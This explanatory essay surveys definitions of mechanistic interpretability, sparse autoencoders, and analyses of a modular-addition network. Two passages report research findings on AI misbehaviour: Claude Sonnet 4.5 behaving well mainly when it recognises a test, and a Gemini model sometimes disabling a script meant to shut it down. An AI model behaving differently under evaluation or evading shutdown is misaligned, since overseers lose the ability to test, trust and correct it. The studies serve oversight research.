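A different objection is that the evidence may fit more than one explanation. Researchers often look for a minimal circuit, the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour on a set of test inputs. A behaviour can have several such circuits. Suppose units A and B in a lender's network both switch on for anyone with more than two late payments, and the network refuses an applicant if either unit is on. A circuit containing only one of the two units, whichever it is, reproduces every decision. A researcher who finds one of these circuits has no reason to look for the other. If she removes the units one at a time, she will see no change either time and may conclude that neither matters.

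Real networks have a similar problem. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate for it, which is called self-repair or the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit sufficient for the test examples may miss redundant pathways and unusual cases, and that several explanations can still fit all the evidence even after extensive work.

Their main example concerns small networks trained on a known mathematical task, group operations, such as combining two reorderings of a set of objects into one. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' algorithm with representation theory, which treats each reordering as a matrix and combines two reorderings by multiplying their matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are sets of related reorderings, such as all those that move the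 first object to the third place. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them.

The lender's two circuits are a problem if success means finding *a* sufficient circuit. Requiring a complete path solves it, because a complete account has to include both units. The group-operation networks raise a different problem, which is that an explanation can seem complete when it isn't. Careful researchers thought they had explained these networks, and later work showed that the explanation was partial. This history doesn't show that several complete explanations were equally correct.

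### What sparse autoencoders assume

Since 2023 the most popular tool for finding features in combinations of neurons has been the sparse autoencoder. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It tries to rebuild each list of activations, x, as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

Each direction d is a candidate feature, and its strength f says how active the feature is for this input. There may be many more directions than neurons, but for any one input nearly all the strengths should be zero. In a common version, training minimises

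‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and no strength can be negative. The second term penalises active features, much as the lasso penalises non-zero weights. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a name, or have a language model do so. The tool that Xie and Al-Moubayed used on GPT-2 Small worked in this way.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sparse autoencoders to show that the concepts such a method finds are partly the researcher's, though they can look like the network's own because nobody specifies the features in advance. The method assumes that features are directions that add together and that few are active at once. One design keeps only the strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero, which adds the assumption that weakly active features are seldom important.

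A hypothetical network might store the time of day as two numbers that give the position of the hour hand on a clock face, and add hours by rotating that position. A sparse autoencoder has to describe the circle with separate directions, so it might produce one feature for "around three o'clock" and another for "around five". Allowing more features would make each one narrower. Each would respond to real activations, but none would show that the network rotates a position on a circle. Barez and colleagues say there is substantial evidence that some real representations do not fit the assumption that they are simple directions, though many others fit it well enough for researchers to detect and steer them. They add that an autoencoder with low reconstruction error may still not capture the network's computation.

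Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gives the most detailed account of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. The team spent much of 2024 on the method, improving measures such as reconstruction error without learning what a given error meant for understanding a model. It then tried the method on specific tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. However, the features did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, including a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team kept using sparse autoencoders for exploration but gave further work on them a lower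 priority.

*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, cites the same weakness, that not all such features are interpretable or useful, as one reason to let people question and edit models in ordinary language. It also warns that a model's own explanations are unreliable evidence of what happens inside it, so this approach would still need mechanistic checks.

### Defining the field by its uses

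In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, who included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, described mechanistic interpretability as understanding the mechanisms behind networks' capabilities in order to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. Understanding mechanisms is still required under this definition, but as a means to those goals.

One can go further and drop the requirement. An engineer who agrees with Krishnan that interpretability is only a means might count as interpretability anything that helps her predict, repair or improve a model, whether it is a circuit, a test score or a fact about the training data. Suppose a lender's network wrongly refuses many applicants from one district. One engineer traces the units responsible and edits them, but because her account is slightly wrong, the network starts approving people who cannot repay. A colleague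 notices that the training data contain hardly any loans from that district, adds some, and retrains the network successfully. His work counts as interpretability under a definition based on usefulness, but not under the strict definitions.

This standard makes it easy to compare methods fairly, since a complicated method has to beat a simple one at the same task. But a repair can meet the standard for reasons nobody knows, and then fail when conditions change. The colleague also could not have succeeded without knowing that the network was refusing the wrong people.

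In its statement, Google DeepMind's team, a leading group in the field, moved most of the way to the usefulness standard. Neel Nanda, who helped found the field, leads the team. When the podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda in 2025, he reported that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability Nanda had once hoped for was "probably dead". In the statement, the team describes a move away from complete reverse engineering and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It measures progress on "proxy tasks", which researchers can attempt on current models and which resemble the problems they expect later. In a companion post, Google DeepMind adds that significant impact does not require near-complete understanding.

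The team's leading example, which Nanda also used in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), came from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers compared its activations for a pair of contrasting prompts, took the difference as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers did not know how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this single direction.

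Google DeepMind said it made the change because progress towards full reverse engineering had been disappointing, self-repair made causal experiments hard to interpret, and the behaviour that now mattered unfolded over long chains of reasoning and many uses of outside tools. In one investigation, the team studied a Gemini model's actions and written reasoning without examining its internals. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and its reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. The team concedes that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, but considers the name unimportant.

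### The defence of full understanding

Other researchers kept the older aim. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* described language models trained to compute in simpler steps that people can trace. Most of the models' weights are zero, so each unit connects to few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a forum post about the same work, acknowledges that mechanistic interpretability has been less immediately useful than other approaches and calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

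Leo Gao, who worked on it, defended the goal of full understanding in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares practical methods to printing a few values to find a fault in a program, and full understanding to using a debugger that shows the program's whole state and exposes mistakes the programmer did not know she was making. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working on future models.

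As evidence of progress, Gao compares his group's results with a well-known circuit from 2022. That circuit explained a simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the layers of ordinary neurons. The newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the progress, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his group trained new models to be easy to read, while the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model. Rudin also recommended restricting a model's form so that people can read it, but she had in mind models that people would use for real decisions.

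Gao admits that he has no watertight definition of full understanding and that it may be impossible. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise, so they use weaker measures and hope to raise the standard over time. A commenter on the essay replied that the aim was unattainable, because answering any question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, and this requires knowing the whole model. The commenter added that if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable, it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the practical one.

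### Where a 2026 survey draws the boundary

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers both programmes. It has two criteria for counting an analysis as mechanistic. The analysis must deal with the model's internals, such as its neurons, attention heads, features or learned parameters, and it must make causal claims, which researchers support by intervening on those internals. A later passage defines the field more loosely, as examining internal computations in relation to behaviour, and does not mention interventions.

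The survey's two criteria exclude benchmark tests and methods such as SHAP and LIME, which relate inputs to outputs. They also exclude a probe that only reads information from activations, but the probe becomes part of a mechanistic analysis when a researcher uses the probe's direction to change the model's behaviour. Of the three studies of attention heads, the criteria include Voita's and Olsson's but exclude Clark's, as does the narrow technical use of the term.

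Work can fall within the boundary without giving a complete path, or even an explanation. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets both criteria because its researchers subtracted a direction from the model's activations and observed a change in its behaviour. Google DeepMind says the same project was not mechanistic interpretability, because its main result was an application rather than understanding. Barez and colleagues reduce the conflict by grading claims within the field. They consider evidence that an intervention changes a behaviour much weaker than evidence that identifies the mechanism behind it.

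## One small network judged by each definition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. The correct answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. This network is a good case for comparing definitions because researchers have studied few networks so thoroughly and anyone can check its answers.

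The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. Every number is a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ordinary units, and about 227,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a penalty on large weights. It had memorised these pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but it kept getting other pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes, when its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

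### Addition on a circle

An ordinary clock adds modulo 12. Five hours after nine o'clock, it is two o'clock. The network uses the same idea. It places each number a on a circle and represents its position by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers (30 degrees on a clock). It then combines the positions of a and b according to two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

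sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every candidate answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

For 9 + 5 on the clock, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the 5. The identities give

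cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position of 2 on the clock. Answer 2 therefore scores 0.5² + 0.87², which is 1 apart from rounding. Answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and answer 8, directly opposite 2, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would get almost the same score. The network therefore uses five circles, on which a step of one is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. Nanda and colleagues call the numerators the key frequencies. On any one circle, some wrong answers still score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. Adding the five cosines solves this problem, as the table shows. The sum in the table weights them equally,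 although the network's weights differ somewhat.

| Candidate answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Wrong by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the weights leading from the 512 units to the scores consist almost entirely of ten wave patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with the remainder making up less than 0.55 per cent of the total size. The quantities the network multiplies by these patterns closely matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as the algorithm requires. Of the 512 units, 433 largely followed a formula with a single frequency.

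The researchers then replaced the activations of those 433 units with the values from the formulas. The network's loss, the measure of error used in training, rose by only 3 per cent, and its accuracy did not change. When they removed the ten directions from the units' activations, the network did worse than if it had considered all answers equally likely. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell by half, so the parts that the algorithm did not explain had been making the network slightly worse.

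Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. The researchers also applied their interventions to earlier stages of training and found that the circuit had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, though accuracy on unseen pairs did not reflect this.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues had described what entered and left the layer of ordinary units, but not how the layer turned one into the other. They explained this step in a related kind of network. Each unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates an integral equal to ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), where k sets the frequency. They used this account to calculate limits on the layer's error without running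 the network on every input. They could not have done so if the account were badly wrong.

### Applying the definitions

The network is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, because one answer takes about 277,000 multiplications. Someone who could do the earlier loan network's 4,050 multiplications in a weekend would need more than a year of weekends. With a table of cosines, she could work through the five-circle algorithm in about 1,150 multiplications, perhaps in an afternoon, but she would be simulating the researchers' description rather than the network.

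The network does better on decomposability, which it largely meets if meanings found by experiment count. A single weight means nothing to a reader, but after the analysis most units belong to a known frequency and the ten wave patterns have exact meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which restates Lipton's levels, treats every simulatable model as decomposable too. The reverse does not hold for this network, which is largely decomposable but not simulatable.

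Fidelity depends on the form of the explanation. A TREPAN tree with the usual limit of 15 questions has 16 leaves, so it can give at most 16 of the 113 answers. Each answer is correct for the same number of pairs, so the tree could agree with the network on at most about 14 per cent of them. Even a tree of unlimited size would need a leaf for each of the 12,769 pairs if each question involved only one number, because changing either number changes the answer. The rule "add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" agrees with the network on almost every pair, though it doesn't describe the circles and cosines the network uses.

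SHAP would divide the credit for an answer between the two numbers. Suppose the network gives the right answer a probability of 1. If only one number is known, every answer is equally likely, so the probability is 1/113. Adding the other number raises it to 1, whichever number comes first. Averaging over both orders gives each number half the increase, or about 0.496. The division is fair, but it is the same for every pair and shows nothing about how the network adds.

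A human simulation test would favour the explanation with the least information about the internals. People who learned only that the network adds modulo 113 could predict nearly all its answers, while people who had to work with cosines would be slower and probably make more mistakes. The result would change if the experimenters first damaged the network by keeping only the circle with frequency 14. Readers of the trigonometric account could then predict that the network would tend to confuse answers that differ by 8, while people who knew only that it adds could not.

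The trigonometric account does best when judged as a causal explanation of the network's internals. It meets both of Barez and colleagues' criteria because it concerns internal parts and rests on interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the work as evidence that networks can learn genuine algorithms, but their requirement of a causal chain without gaps is harder to meet while the layer of ordinary units is unexplained. Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions also seem to rule out this explanation, although Barez and colleagues say it correctly predicted two further effects.

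### The same answers from another algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they called the algorithm above the Clock and reported that some networks used another, the Pizza. The Pizza appeared in networks whose attention gave both numbers the same fixed weight. Such a network averages the two positions instead of multiplying their cosines and sines.

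On a clock with 12 numbers, the average of 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to 7. The average of 1 and 1 is 1, on the rim. Since 7 and 1 are opposite each other, both averages lie on the same line through the centre. So does the average of every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock, and each other sum has its own line. The network can identify the line by doubling the angle. The 7 is at 210 degrees, which doubles to 420, the same angle as 60 degrees, where the 2 is. The 1 is at 30 degrees, which also doubles to 60.

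This algorithm struggles with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Both 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 average to the exact centre, though their answers are 0 and 2. The formula for the scores has an extra factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite positions:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 9 and 5, the factor is 0.5. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of answers right and failed when a and b differed by particular amounts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

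Both kinds of network got every answer right. Judged by fidelity, each would therefore be a perfect explanation of the other, and the rule "add, and subtract 59 if necessary" would explain both equally well. However, their full output scores differed, so outputs can contain more evidence than the final answers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute how different the networks are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they re-examined one published network of each kind. In both, the values entering the ordinary units formed the flat disc that averaging produces, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. They concluded that both kinds use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally. If so, Nanda and colleagues were right about the circles, the frequencies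 and the final scoring, but wrong about how their network combines the two numbers.

That conclusion may not extend to other designs. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the multiplication algorithm in a recurrent network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the products of cosines and sines in a model that takes images of the numbers and generates an image of the answer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a different shape in networks that receive the two positions side by side. These networks keep both positions, which takes four dimensions instead of two. The researchers still count them in the same family because the disc is a projection of the larger shape.

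Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes one general algorithm for all the networks it studied. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one candidate in every group. A Clock and a Pizza could both be versions of this algorithm, just as two programs can sort a list by the same method but store it differently.

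Looking inside a network does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. For modular addition, though, each round of work has produced a more specific account. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain simple two-layer networks completely. Each unit gives noisy evidence at one frequency, and the noise cancels when many units contribute, as in a majority vote.

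Internal structure can even be easier to understand than behaviour. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained with so many wrong labels that they never learned to add, and got only 0.40 per cent of answers right. But when the researchers measured the positions of the waves in the weights and built idealised networks from them, those networks got 95.8 per cent right. An explanation with high fidelity to the original networks would have to reproduce their wrong answers.

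### A linear model with ten inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear model that has ten inputs, including late payments with a weight of −0.8. Anyone can calculate a score with ten multiplications and read the effect of each input from its weight. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested people on both abilities, with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and questions about how the output behaves as one variable changes. A loan officer with a calculator should do well on both kinds of question for this model.

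The formula has perfect fidelity because it is the model. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, each input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. For an applicant with two late payments, when the average is one, the value for late payments is −0.8. A mechanistic researcher would have almost nothing to do, because the model has no hidden units and the formula already shows the effect of changing any of its parts.

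| Definition | Addition network | Ten-input linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No, about 277,000 multiplications | Yes, ten multiplications |
| Decomposability | Mostly, after long analysis | Yes, from the start |
| Fidelity of a simple substitute | At most 14 per cent for a small tree, nearly 100 for the rule of addition | 100 per cent, since the formula is the model |
| SHAP explanation | Half the credit to each number, every time | Exact, and different for each applicant |
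| Human simulation test | Easy to pass without knowing the internals | Easy to pass with the formula |
| Causal account of internals | Detailed and well tested, with the middle step disputed | Complete, with nothing to discover |

### Where the definitions part

People ask different questions about the two models. A refused applicant wants to know why the linear model turned her down, and its weights show the reason. With the addition network, the puzzle was how it got 7 from 100 + 20. Why it gave that answer needs no explanation, since 7 is correct. *Unboxing the Black Box* associates explainability with "why?" and interpretability with "how?". For the linear model, one formula answers both questions, so the difference is easy to overlook.

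The two explanations also have different audiences. The lender's explanation fails if applicants and loan officers can't follow it, whereas the trigonometric account can be right even if only specialists understand it.

The lender also chose the linear model for its readable form and could drop an input that confused people. Nanda and colleagues chose a small network and left out some standard components, but training produced the circles, and the researchers had to find them. This separates mechanistic interpretability more from Rudin's readable models than from the rest of the older work, because TREPAN and LIME also start from a finished model.

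The definitions differ most in their tests. Earlier researchers compared outputs, counted rules or measured how well people performed. On the linear model, these tests agree with causal experiments, because anyone who knows the formula can predict both the score and the effect of changing a weight. On the addition network, the rule of addition passes the output tests, but someone who knows only that rule cannot predict the effect of removing a frequency.

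### What carried over

Despite these differences, mechanistic researchers kept much of the older definitions. Nanda and colleagues explained their network by giving its parts meanings, which is Lipton's decomposability with the meanings discovered afterwards. They also read weights much as a lender reads those of a linear model. The last step of the addition network is very nearly a linear model with ten inputs, the cosine and sine of w(a + b) for five frequencies w. Discovering what these inputs were was harder than reading their weights, which for each candidate answer c are proportional to cos(wc) and sin(wc).

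In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) revived forward simulation with language models in place of people. They used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2, an older model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, GPT-4 receives pieces of text with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the score measures how well these predictions match the real ones.

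If the explanation is "names of months", the predictions would be high for "May" in "She left in May". The score would be high if the real neuron were active on "May", "June" and "October" and on little else, and lower if it responded to every capitalised word.

This is close to the test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for people, except that the target is an internal activation instead of the model's output. The change removes the weakness that appeared with the addition network, because knowing how to add is enough to predict that network's answers but not the activation of one of its units.

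The first results were poor. Of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of those neurons "not very interesting". GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, though it improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations. Some neurons may also be polysemantic, and no short description can cover those.

Even a high score leaves the mechanism unknown. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. Nanda and colleagues had also put the predicted activations of their 433 units back into the network and checked that it could still add.
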